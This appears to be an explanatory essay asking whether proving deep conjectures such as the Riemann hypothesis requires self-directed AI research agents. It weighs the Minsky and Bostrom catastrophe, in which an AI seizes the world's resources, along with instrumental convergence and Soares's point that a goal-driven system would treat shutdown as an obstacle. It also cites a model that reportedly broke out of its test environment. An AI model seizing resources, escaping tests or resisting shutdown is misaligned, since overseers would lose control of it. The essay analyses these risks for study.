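# Do the deepest open problems in mathematics require long-running autonomous AI agents?

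## What is the question, and what would count as long-horizon agency?

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment in AI safety. Someone asks an AI to settle a famous open problem in mathematics. The AI works out that more computing power would improve its chances, so it takes over the world's resources to build that power. The idea is usually credited to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, but only at second hand. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report his suggestion in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. In their version, the program turns all of Earth's resources into supercomputers. The passage is reprinted in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short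 reference entry on a site for safety researchers, lists Minsky only as the possible origin.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a machine that is asked to solve an unnamed mathematical problem, uses up the whole solar system to do it, and kills the person who asked. Bostrom, a philosopher, blamed the designers for mistakenly making a subgoal the machine's top priority. His *Superintelligence* (2014) names the problem as the Riemann hypothesis and removes this mistake. The AI has exactly the goal its makers intended, to find out whether the hypothesis is true, but it converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as well as possible, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. The proof is harmless, and all the damage comes from the hardware, a kind of failure Bostrom calls "infrastructure profusion".

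Russell and Norvig make a milder claim, that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards even if its only job is chess or theorem proving. They attribute the danger to self-modification, whereas Bostrom attributes it to the goal.

Both tellings assume that a system is more likely to solve a problem this deep if it keeps going, plans its own research and gathers its own computing power. If that is right, anyone who wants such proofs has to build such a system. They can get the proofs without building anything like the machine in the story if fixed-budget question answering is enough. In that setup, a system gets a problem and a preset limit on time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), returns an answer and stops.

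In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The question can therefore be tested against the record of how this and other proofs came about.

The choice of problem makes the test fair. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, calling the hypothesis the challenge that people most often named in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky concedes that one could suspect earlier AI systems of solving only the famous problems that happened to suit them. That suspicion is harder to hold about a problem fixed decades beforehand. But his point is about capability, and a very capable system may still have no research agenda of its own.

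### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) thin out as numbers grow. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up those chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are below x:

Li(x) = ∫₂ˣ dt / ln t

The estimate is very good. Below one trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the formula overshoots by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error always stays about this small, never growing much faster than the square root of x. Writing π(x) for the true count, there is a constant C such that

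|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · ln x for every x from 2 upwards.

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 version concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the infinite sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends naturally to all complex numbers s except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, so that they lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave's height grows roughly like x to the power σ, where σ is the zero's real part. Zeros off the line would come in pairs, mirrored on either side of it, so if there were any, at least one would have real part above 1/2 and its wave would eventually outgrow √x.

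A machine could have refuted the hypothesis by finding one zero off the critical line, but checking zeros could never have proved it, because there are infinitely many. A solar system full of hardware would therefore have helped with a proof only to the extent that hardware can produce ideas or improve the search for them, a limit the thought experiment leaves out.

### Five conditions

The catastrophe follows only if five things hold at once.

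1. The goal has no limit on resources. It covers the answer and nothing else, so that an hour on one server and a dismantled planet rank equally if both lead to a proof. Bostrom allows for the exception himself: a goal with a built-in penalty for sweeping effects on the world would change the result.
2. The goal is persistent, which means that the system keeps pursuing it beyond the task or run in which it received it. (A run is one launch of an AI system on a task, from the first prompt until the system stops or someone stops it.) An AI whose aim lapses at the end of the afternoon has no use for next year's supercomputers.
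3. The AI is free to choose its means. Buying machines, or stealing them, is among the options it weighs, alongside trying another lemma.
4. It has access to the outside world. Bostrom assumes a great deal here, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power that nobody can stop the machine. He also thinks that the first opening could be narrow, since an AI that can only exchange text with a human gatekeeper might persuade the gatekeeper to let it out.
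5. Extra compute never stops being useful. However much the AI already has, a little more must raise its chance of success.

The fifth could apply even after the AI has the proof, though it looks like the weakest because one would expect the AI to stop then. Bostrom gives the example of a factory AI that has to make at least one million paperclips. After making them, it keeps going, because a sensible reasoner never puts the probability of a miscount at exactly zero, and another batch always lowers that probability a little. If told to make exactly one million, it counts them again, inspects each one again, and builds more hardware in case it has overlooked something. A target of anywhere between 999,000 and 1,001,000 leaves the same doubt. An AI with a finished proof is in the same position, since it may have misread the proof or may misremember having checked it.

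Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. Let ε be the probability the AI assigns to having failed, and δ the amount by which further checking would lower ε. Halting is then worth 1 − ε and continuing is worth 1 − ε + δ, so any δ above zero favours continuing. If the goal also includes a penalty c for continuing, then continuing is worth 1 − ε + δ − c, and the AI halts as soon as δ falls below c. So the fifth condition causes harm only in combination with the first, and even a small penalty on resource use is enough to end the process. The hard part is making c cover everything that people care about. For example, a penalty for using the laboratory's own servers would not discourage the AI from using someone else's.

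Bostrom also considers an AI that accepts the first plan with, say, a 95 percent chance of success. He objects that the first plan it finds might be the all-consuming one. This argument is weaker than the others, because it shows only that the design isn't guaranteed to be safe and gives no reason to expect the bad plan to come first. But his overall claim is modest. He says that it is much easier to convince oneself that one has a fix than to have one.

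Extra compute can also help earlier, while the AI is still looking for a proof. How much it helps at that stage depends on the mathematics and the search method, not on endless self-doubt. The case for long-running agents rests on this earlier benefit, while Bostrom's argument that the machine would never halt rests on the later one, so a person could accept either argument and reject the other.

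### What a Lean check establishes

Alpöge released his proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. No referee could have read it. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

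Lean treats a statement as a specification and a proof as a piece of data that has to fit it. Take this line:

`theorem t : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof follows. Here the proof is the single word `rfl`, which works when both sides compute to the same value. Serious proofs run to thousands or millions of lines, and people usually write them with commands that build the underlying data automatically. An AI can write proofs too. Neither the commands nor the AI has to be reliable, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof against a short list of logical rules. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) think this design, in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs, makes Lean well suited to mathematics by AI. Users can also export a finished proof and run it through other checkers, a feature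 that Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura (2026), stresses in a talk also titled *Lean*.

Someone can still fool people with Lean code, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists the ways. The code has to compile on other people's machines, and the build has to include the file that contains the main theorem. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, because users can add false axioms or skip a step with the command `sorry`. Users can also name a complicated formula `TheRiemannHypothesis`, whatever it actually says, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Somebody who knows both Lean and the subject therefore has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should.

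For the Riemann hypothesis, that last job was already done, because Mathlib contained a statement that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. Two independent tools matched the library's theorem with Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the export, and two of them have formal soundness proofs, which assume that set theory is sound. Together, these checks leave very little reason to doubt the result.

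Lean checks a proof the same way whatever produced it, so a proof from a single prompt and one from an agent that worked autonomously for ten years would get the same result. The check establishes that the theorem is true, but evidence of agency has to come from logs, prompts, dates and the testimony of the people involved.

Lean does change what a long search can look like, though. A lemma that has passed the kernel can serve as a checkpoint, a checked and saved intermediate result that later work can start from. The kernel's acceptance of the final theorem is also a clear signal to stop. A program instructed to halt when Lean accepts the theorem halts at that point, with no probability ε left to reduce.

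### Inner and outer loops

Most AI systems that do mathematics run a model in a loop. For example, the model tries a lemma, Lean rejects it, and the model reads the error message and tries something else. A model that uses tools, sees the results and decides what to do next is an agent. The steps a system takes by itself within a run make up the inner loop. The outer loop consists of decisions about which problem to attack, how much compute to spend and when to stop.

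Suppose a mathematician gives an agent a conjecture and a compute budget of ten million tokens. The agent uses up the budget in four hundred attempts without proving the conjecture, but it does prove two lemmas, which Lean accepts. The mathematician reads them, thinks the second is promising, and starts a new run from it with five times the budget. The agent's attempts make up the inner loop, while the outer loop includes the mathematician reading the lemmas, choosing the second one and increasing the budget. Those steps by the mathematician may have mattered more than anything the agent did.

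Ordinary software can run the outer loop in place of a person. This software, called a scaffold, feeds prompts to a model, stores its results and starts further calls. A scaffold might restart the agent from its best checkpoint until Lean accepts a proof or the money runs out. It could follow that rule for a month without anyone reconsidering whether the problem was worth the expense. Alternatively, a model could run the outer loop and use its own judgment to decide when to restart and whether the problem is still worth pursuing. A month of work may produce an equally long log either way, but the machine is running its own research only if a model makes these decisions.

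The boundary is less clear when one agent directs others. A lead agent that assigns subproblems and drops unpromising ones is making small-scale outer-loop decisions, but within a run whose problem and total budget were set by a person. The run still has a human outer loop as long as those limits hold, so it is useful to find out whether any such system can get itself more compute than people allotted to it.

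### Four axes

Long-horizon research agency here means pursuing one research goal over weeks or months while choosing subproblems, methods and resources without human direction. The term combines four properties that can vary separately.

Duration is the most visible feature of long-horizon agency, but it is easy to misread. A reported figure for how long an AI worked could mean elapsed time, total compute or the length of the longest unbroken line of work. If a thousand copies of a model work in parallel for one hour, they use about six weeks of machine time, but no copy has to sustain a plan for more than an hour.

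Stored results are whatever is kept from one call of the model to the next, such as notes, programs, failed attempts and checked lemmas. Good storage can substitute for a long attention span. If each call starts from the best checkpoint so far, a chain of short calls can make substantial progress even though no single call involves a long plan.

Control over means and resources covers choosing the method, the subproblem and the size of the budget. A system can control some of these without the others. Laboratories routinely let a model choose its own line of proof, which is fairly harmless, but a model that can rent its own servers is a different kind of system because it controls some of its own resources.

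The scope of the goal may be one question, one measurable score, or a whole field of research. Scope also includes whether the goal remains after the run ends.

The table places typical cases of five kinds of system on these axes. In an evolutionary search, a model repeatedly proposes changes to stored candidates, a program scores the results, and the best are kept. An agent team is a group of agents, often large, that work on one problem and exchange messages.

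| System | Duration | Stored results | Control over means and resources | Scope of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Minutes to hours, up to a preset limit | None after the answer | Chooses its reasoning; has no say over the budget | One question |
| Single agent with tools | Minutes to days | Files and notes from the run | Chooses tools and steps; a person sets the budget | One task |
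| Evolutionary search | Hours to weeks | A large store of scored candidates | The model proposes; a fixed program scores, selects and repeats | A higher score on one fixed measure |
| Agent team | Hours to weeks | Shared files, messages and checked lemmas | Agents divide the work and choose methods; people set the total budget | One problem, with subproblems that the agents pick |
| Self-directed research program | Weeks or months, with no preset end | A lasting record that the system organises itself | Chooses subproblems, methods and how much compute to use | A research goal that outlives any single run |

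Only the bottom row of the table is long-horizon research agency in the full sense. Evolutionary search belongs near the top by control and scope, with the single prompt, because the model at its centre controls almost nothing. Judging agency by duration and storage would instead put it near the bottom, next to the self-directed program, because it can run for weeks and accumulate thousands of results.

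Some axes matter much more than others to the five conditions of the catastrophe. Freedom to choose means and access to the world fall under control, and the unlimited, persistent goal falls under scope. Duration is not one of the conditions, and storage matters only because a persistent goal has to be stored somewhere. The fifth condition, the endless usefulness of compute, has no column because it depends on the problem and on how the system values its answer. An AI that spent one afternoon acquiring servers could therefore be closer to Minsky's story than one that spent three months on a proof.

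A piece of work counts as long-horizon research agency only if the record shows that the system itself, rather than a person or a fixed rule, chose the subproblems and methods and decided how much compute to spend, and that it did so for weeks in pursuit of one goal. A mathematician restarting a model every morning for a month does not qualify, nor does a scaffold that launches ten thousand attempts and keeps the one that Lean accepts.

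One clear case of a fixed-budget run solving a deep problem would show that the problem did not require an agent with its own research program. A success by a self-directed agent would prove much less, since a shorter run with a better prompt might have found the same proof. To argue that agency is necessary, one needs either a pattern of failures across systems that lack it or a reason to expect such failures from the nature of deep problems.

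## Why would a deep problem need an agent that runs its own research?

Long before any machine could settle the Riemann hypothesis, writers on AI risk argued that a machine able to do it would probably have aims of its own. The state of number theory gave mathematicians a separate reason to doubt that a system could produce the proof in one sitting. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions.

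### From search to goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He reasoned that a system seeking some goal will do better if it understands and improves itself, so it will tend to do both. As it improves, it will tend to turn its goals into a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. It will also protect itself and gather resources, because both make most goals easier to reach. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says they appear "unless explicitly counteracted". The general thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, is now called instrumental convergence.

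For deep problems this is half an argument. It leads from having a goal to wanting resources, and gives no reason to think that a theorem prover must have a goal in the first place. Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing half in September 2021, in a written debate with Richard Ngo, a researcher who was more hopeful about AI. The transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky wanders a good deal, but one line of reasoning in it runs roughly like this:

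1. A hard problem is a search. Solving it means finding an input, such as a move, a design or a plan, whose results score well.
2. Hard problems contain many subproblems. Training will usually hit on one set of general patterns that handles all of them before it hits on a separate trick for each.
3. General patterns carry over to new problems. Nobody can make a system very good at driving red cars and leave it far from being able to drive blue ones.
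4. So a system that training has made superhuman at deep intellectual problems is probably close to one that can plan and act in the world.

Yudkowsky applied this to mathematics too. "Human math is very much about goals", he wrote, since people set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, using brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans. Ngo answered that human math is tied to goals because evolution shaped those brains to survive and compete all day. He argued that engineers can instead train a network on theorems alone, and that such a network might understand mathematics far better than any person without having any aims about the world.

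Yudkowsky conceded more about theorem proving than his reputation would suggest. He imagined that people needed only a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. It might then be possible to build "a shallow mind" that memorises huge numbers of proof patterns through self-play and uses broad memory and deep search to compensate for its lack of understanding. Something would have to direct the search, perhaps a framework like the one around AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. But that framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work. He also limited the example to a theorem "only mildly far out of human reach", and in 2021 nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis fitted that description.

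His reasons for treating proofs as a special case matter more than the example. Unlike science, a formal proof doesn't require hypotheses about the real world, planned experiments, or results that people can understand and judge. The Alignment Newsletter (2022), summarising the debate, describes Yudkowsky's argument as one about "high-impact, world-rewriting plans", and a proof is not a plan. Only the point about the cars, that training may produce other abilities as a by-product, still applies to mathematics. It gives us reason to worry about what else a great theorem prover could do, but not to think that the prover must use those other abilities to find its proofs.

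Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, later shifted the argument from depth to duration. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) starts from the fact that long tasks in a large and surprising world keep going wrong. A system can finish such a task only if it keeps returning to the same target after each setback. Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about feelings. For example, people might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. On this view, wanting and the ability to complete long tasks are the same thing described in two ways. Soares adds, with less argument by his own account, that the target need not be the one the trainers intended, and that a system skilled at removing obstacles would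 treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Much here depends on what kind of obstacle the system faces. Soares has in mind a world where unexpected things happen to the planner, but a theorem doesn't change while a system tries to prove it. Approaches do fail, and something has to bring the system back to the theorem afterwards, but a scaffold can do that with a line of code. By Soares's definition, the model and the scaffold together would then want the proof, to a small degree. They would keep going after any number of failed lemmas, but a full disk or an unpaid bill would stop them. This is consistent with Soares's view, since he allows for degrees of wanting, but it means that a system can meet his definition in mathematics without the wider skill at removing obstacles that makes the thesis alarming.

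In a critical review posted below Soares's essay, the reviewer accepts the link and suggests three ways to manage it. An AI could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override the other aim. It could want things in a way that never leads it to turn on people. Or people could decline to build such systems and keep humans in the loop, for instance by using AI only to answer questions.

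Soares says his point seems almost tautological, which makes it hard to test. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It*, gives a more testable version. It says that AIs become more driven as companies train them on harder problems, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Records of how models behave can support this claim or count against it.

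### Tools, agents and cheap checks

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described an alternative to AI agents, which he called a tool. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the result, while an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick a driver who prefers another. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in most software, and that people should expect advanced AI to be a tool by default.

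Mathematics suits the distinction unusually well. Once a system has displayed a proof, nothing is left to execute.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern disagrees with Karnofsky, making an economic argument and a technical one. The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, improving the machine can't make the whole process more than 1/h times faster. In share trading, a human who takes up half the time limits the gain to a factor of two, which is ruinous. The same limit is easier to tolerate in research. A mathematician who spends an hour reading the results of each nine-hour run takes up a tenth of the time, which limits the gain to a factor of ten, and few theorems lose their value if they are proved a week later.

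Gwern's technical argument is that agents are better than tools at thinking as well as acting, which makes it more relevant to deep problems. It starts with a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has had enough training to learn when action is useless. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. Gwern admits that a reader could accept this proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

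To show that they are not, he collects cases in which a system does better by choosing what to look at, how long to compute, or which data to learn from. The gain can be very large. Suppose a learner must locate an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and can find out which side of the cut-off any given point is on. With randomly drawn points, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to come within ε of the cut-off. If it always picks the middle of the remaining interval, it needs about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one in a thousand, that means about ten points instead of roughly a thousand.

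Gwern's other example is a robot arm learning to grip. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studies the collection has nothing to learn from. But a system that can try a movement, keep what nearly worked and try again will make progress. Similarly, random sequences of valid proof steps almost never end in an interesting theorem, so a system that can follow up its own near misses has a large advantage.

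An agent can make all of those choices in the inner loop, though. Gwern himself describes networks that spend more computation on the hard parts of a problem "within a given computational budget". An agent that picks its own next lemma already has the advantage of the learner that picks its own points. It doesn't need the power to decide whether the conjecture deserves another month of work, or a way to pay for that month. So the essay makes a good case for tools, feedback and freedom of method within a run, but a much weaker case for long-horizon research agency. The essay also only compares agents with less efficient ways of searching, and greater efficiency would show that a deep problem requires an agent only if nobody could afford the less efficient search.

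*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, argues that when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because it is itself an unusually effective resource. This argument is persuasive when the question calls for a plan. A tool asked for a proof can return a proof or nothing. But if a university asked the same tool how to get a proof, the best advice might be to run the tool as an agent for a year, and the university would have to decide whether to do so.

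Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a middle way, in which advanced AI consists of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources and then stopping. According to Gwern, Drexler accepted that agency has benefits but still expected narrow tools to win economically. For a conjecture, one service might propose lemmas, another look for counterexamples and a third write Lean code, with none of them handling the whole project. Calls lasting a few minutes could add up to months of research. A sceptic can reply that the collection behaves like an agent. As with any scaffold, that depends on whether a model decides which service to call next and when to give up. Drexler did not offer this proposal as a reason for complacency. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later remark of his that the importance of concerns about agents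 is "assumed, not debated".

Defenders of tools have a further advantage in mathematics because a proof is easy to check however someone found it. Bostrom had noted that people can sometimes verify an answer with little effort and without trusting its source, and a formal proof is the extreme case. An alphabet of k symbols allows kⁿ possible texts of length n, but Lean's kernel has to check only the one it is given. This removes one argument for putting something like a human mathematician at the centre of the system, which is that somebody reliable has to vouch for the result. It doesn't make the proof any easier to find.

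### New theory and the human record

The kernel can judge only finished statements and their proofs. Someone halfway through a deep problem mostly has other things, such as a definition that seems right or an analogy that holds in the easy cases. Many mathematicians thought that the Riemann hypothesis would require years of work at that stage. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, explained why in March 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel's *Terence Tao*. Put as premises and a conclusion, his reasoning was roughly this:

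1. Known techniques are not enough. Even for an ordinary paper in a top journal, existing methods typically deal with about 80 percent of the problem, and the authors have to invent something for the rest.
2. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof needed a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked.
3. People reach such things cumulatively. They try an idea, see how it fails, adjust it, and gradually map out what works.
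4. The AI systems of the day did not work cumulatively. Tao compared them to machines that can jump two metres in the air, higher than any human, but cannot grab a handhold partway up a cliff and jump again from there.
5. So "fully autonomous, one-shot approaches" were the wrong way to attack such a problem.

Tao agreed that a single answer within a fixed budget would fall short, but he expected humans to make up the difference. He thought that clever people with extremely powerful AI tools might solve one of these problems, possibly through a kind of collaboration that did not exist yet. An argument for self-directed machines needs one more premise, that the machine itself must accumulate results and steer the work. Tao gave no support for that premise, and a mathematician with a folder of saved lemmas is an obvious counterexample.

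Tao's claim that progress has to be cumulative is harder to answer, because people find it difficult to recognise progress in a new theory. Copernicus put the sun at the centre but predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the Ptolemaic system, which astronomers had been correcting for more than a thousand years. Whether an idea proves fruitful depends on what others later do with it, and Tao doubted that anyone could train a model to judge this by rewarding it. He was talking about science in general, however, and progress is easier to recognise when the target is fixed. A theory built to prove the Riemann hypothesis succeeds if it leads to a proof that the kernel accepts, even if other mathematicians don't yet see the theory's value.

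Patel gave a historical example in support. Johannes Kepler spent some twenty years trying out relationships between the planets' orbits, musical notes and regular solids, many of them nonsense, until Tycho Brahe's precise observations showed him which were true. Patel suggested that a language model could try ideas in the same way. Tao agreed that trying many ideas was part of the work, but said Kepler was lucky, since he had only six data points for his third law. Johann Bode later found a rule for the planets' distances that fitted Uranus and Ceres well but failed badly for Neptune. A proof checker would not accept a claim because of such a coincidence. However, Kepler could use Brahe's data to see that he was off by ten percent, while a proof checker gives no comparable measure of how close a failed strategy came.

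The history of mathematics suggests that deep problems take long, sustained work. Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'* recalls that Andrew Wiles withdrew to his study in 1986 and spent seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof Wiles announced in 1993 had a gap, which took him and Richard Taylor another year to close. Wiles worked much as a long-running autonomous agent would, pursuing one goal with methods he chose himself and no supervisor.

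The history of the proof also weakens the lesson. Wiles started when he did because Kenneth Ribet, building on an idea of Gerhard Frey, had just shown that Fermat's theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Wiles therefore began his seven years of work with the kind of unexpected connection between two areas that Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis needed. Several people had contributed to that connection, and nobody had been running the whole project. Deep mathematics clearly takes long chains of work, but a single mind does not have to direct all of it.

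### Which human delays does a model share?

The seven years Wiles spent on Fermat's Last Theorem depended partly on the problem itself and partly on how people learn, remember and concentrate.

Learning a new field is slow for everyone. Tao, who has worked in many areas, told Patel that he often does it by befriending a specialist who teaches him the basic tricks. A model has already been trained on much of the published literature, and Tao has found AI tools good at running through the standard techniques, often with fewer mistakes than people make. But that training covers only what others have written down, so if a proof needs a new theory, the system has to learn its own definitions as it works.

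A model forgets its own work sooner than a mathematician does. It can recall an obscure lemma from decades ago, but, as Tao told Patel, "you run a new session and it's forgotten what it just did". When Tao was younger, he would master a clever argument, resolve to remember it, and find six months later that he could not reconstruct it, which is partly why he keeps a blog. Notes help both, and a model can keep them without having a persistent goal or control over a budget.

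Wiles also had only one train of thought, whereas a model can run as thousands of copies. Patel imagined giving each of a million copies of Tao a century of subjective research time on a different problem. Tao told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians used to study one problem at a time and can now take on thousands at once with AI. Copies are less useful on a single deep problem if each step depends on the one before. A faster model shortens each step but still has to take the steps in order. For example, nobody can work on the second half of a theory while the definitions in the first half are still changing.

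The remaining difficulty is staying on task. After several months at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre with no teaching and few distractions, Tao runs out of inspiration and surfs the internet. In the 2021 debate, Ngo expected a similar problem in machines. He imagined a system trained on tasks of a few hours or days that reasons very well but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to keep going. Yudkowsky replied that such limits might not hold. He recalled that researchers had trained one early language model on passages of around 380 tokens and that it coped with about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, but Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one either.

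A model can skip much of the time a person spends learning what is already known, and it can try many approaches at once. But it still has to build a new theory step by step, and it remembers less between sessions than a person does unless its work is recorded outside the model. Wiles's seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem are therefore a poor guide to how long a machine would need, though they better illustrate how later ideas in this kind of work depend on earlier ones.

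### What forecasters expected

Almost nobody expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved in 2026. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just days before the announcement. As recently as July, it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't update their old predictions, so the date people actually expected was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

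Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10 percent probability that any further Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, so the probability for it alone must have been lower. Claude's forecast, which Mowshowitz reproduces, was no better. It put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

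We can't tell from these figures what kind of system the forecasters had in mind. Suppose one forecaster believes that only a self-directed research agent could prove the hypothesis, and that such agents will arrive around 2035. Another believes that a single long prompt would be enough, and that models will be able to answer it around 2035. Both enter the same year on Metaculus, although they disagree about whether the proof requires an agent. When the proof comes nine years early, both have to revise their views, but they can't work out from the date alone whether they were wrong about the problem, the models or the method.

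Some forecasting questions also fail to distinguish autonomous research from assistance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert on a panel of 339 gave a 60 percent chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same phrase with superforecasters, as its interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows. The phrase covers both an agent that works alone for a year and a program that fills in the routine lemmas for a human.

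Other questions did touch on method. By late 2025, Metaculus users gave a 38 percent chance of yes on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (Isinlor, 2020). That question separates AI from human solvers but doesn't distinguish between kinds of AI. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) required an AI "operating independently", and its median forecast was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the forecast included time for peer review.

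A few people made predictions about the system itself. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", as Häggström recalls. Patel suggested to Tao that a year would surely come when, on hearing that a Millennium problem had been solved, one should be 95 percent confident that an AI had done it autonomously. Tao answered that humans and AI working together would dominate mathematics for a lot longer. His guess of 2050 was off by 24 years, but his prediction about who would do the work does not depend on the date. It can be tested only by checking the records of that work.

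## How do more attempts, longer thinking and saved results change the chance of a proof?

Tao compared the AI systems of early 2026 to machines that can jump two metres but always start again from the ground. Elementary probability shows how much extra work starting again requires, and the amount depends heavily on how reliable each step is.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of proving a theorem in one run, and every new run starts afresh. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

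1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a run's chance of success is p = 0.001, a single run will almost certainly fail, but 3,000 runs will produce at least one success about 95 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, when p is small, 3/p runs are enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

With a fixed number of attempts, small differences in p can greatly change the chance of success. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in 110 attempts as 10.4 percent if p is 0.001, 66.9 percent if p is 0.01 and 99.6 percent if p is 0.05. The chance of success in k attempts is also never more than k times p, a bound derived in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). If p is one in a billion, 3,000 runs have at most a three in a million chance of success.

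Nobody knows p beforehand. If a mathematician thinks p is equally likely to be 0.001 or zero, and 3,000 runs then fail, the probability that the model can prove the theorem at all drops from 50 percent to about 5 percent. That is a good reason to stop, and a scaffold can apply a rule for stopping at a set probability as easily as a person can.

Benchmarks don't remove this uncertainty. In 2024 Brown and colleagues showed that repeated sampling could greatly increase the number of problems a language model solved, and they fitted curves to the gains. But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a test with n runs per problem can determine only n moments (summary statistics) of the distribution of p, however many problems the test includes. Predicting the results of 3,000 runs from 30 therefore requires an assumption about the hardest problems. *More Bang for the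 Buck* (2026) shows that if enough problems have a p close to zero, the share still unsolved after k runs shrinks only like k to the power −α, for some positive α. With α = 1/2, a hundredfold increase in runs still leaves a tenth of the previously unsolved problems unsolved.

An older test by the research group Epoch AI showed this kind of limit. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 127 runs of GPT-5 and other models from the same period together solved 165 of 290 hard problems. More than one group of runs solved most of those 165, so switching to another company's model added little.

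### Saved steps

Now let the proof have n steps, and let each try at a step succeed with chance q. Imagine a system that loses everything whenever a step fails, and write Eₙ for the average number of tries it needs. It has to complete n − 1 steps and then make one more try, and with probability 1 − q that try sends it back to the beginning:

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − q)Eₙ, so Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/q

Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives

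Eₙ = (q⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − q)

For q = 0.1, the sequence is 10, 110, 1,110 and so on, reaching about 11 billion at the tenth step. A system that saves each checked step needs only 1/q tries per step, or n/q in total, which is 100 for ten steps.

| Chance per try (q) | Steps (n) | Average tries, starting over | Average tries, saving each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 billion | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2,046 | 20 |
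| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 376,000 | 111 |

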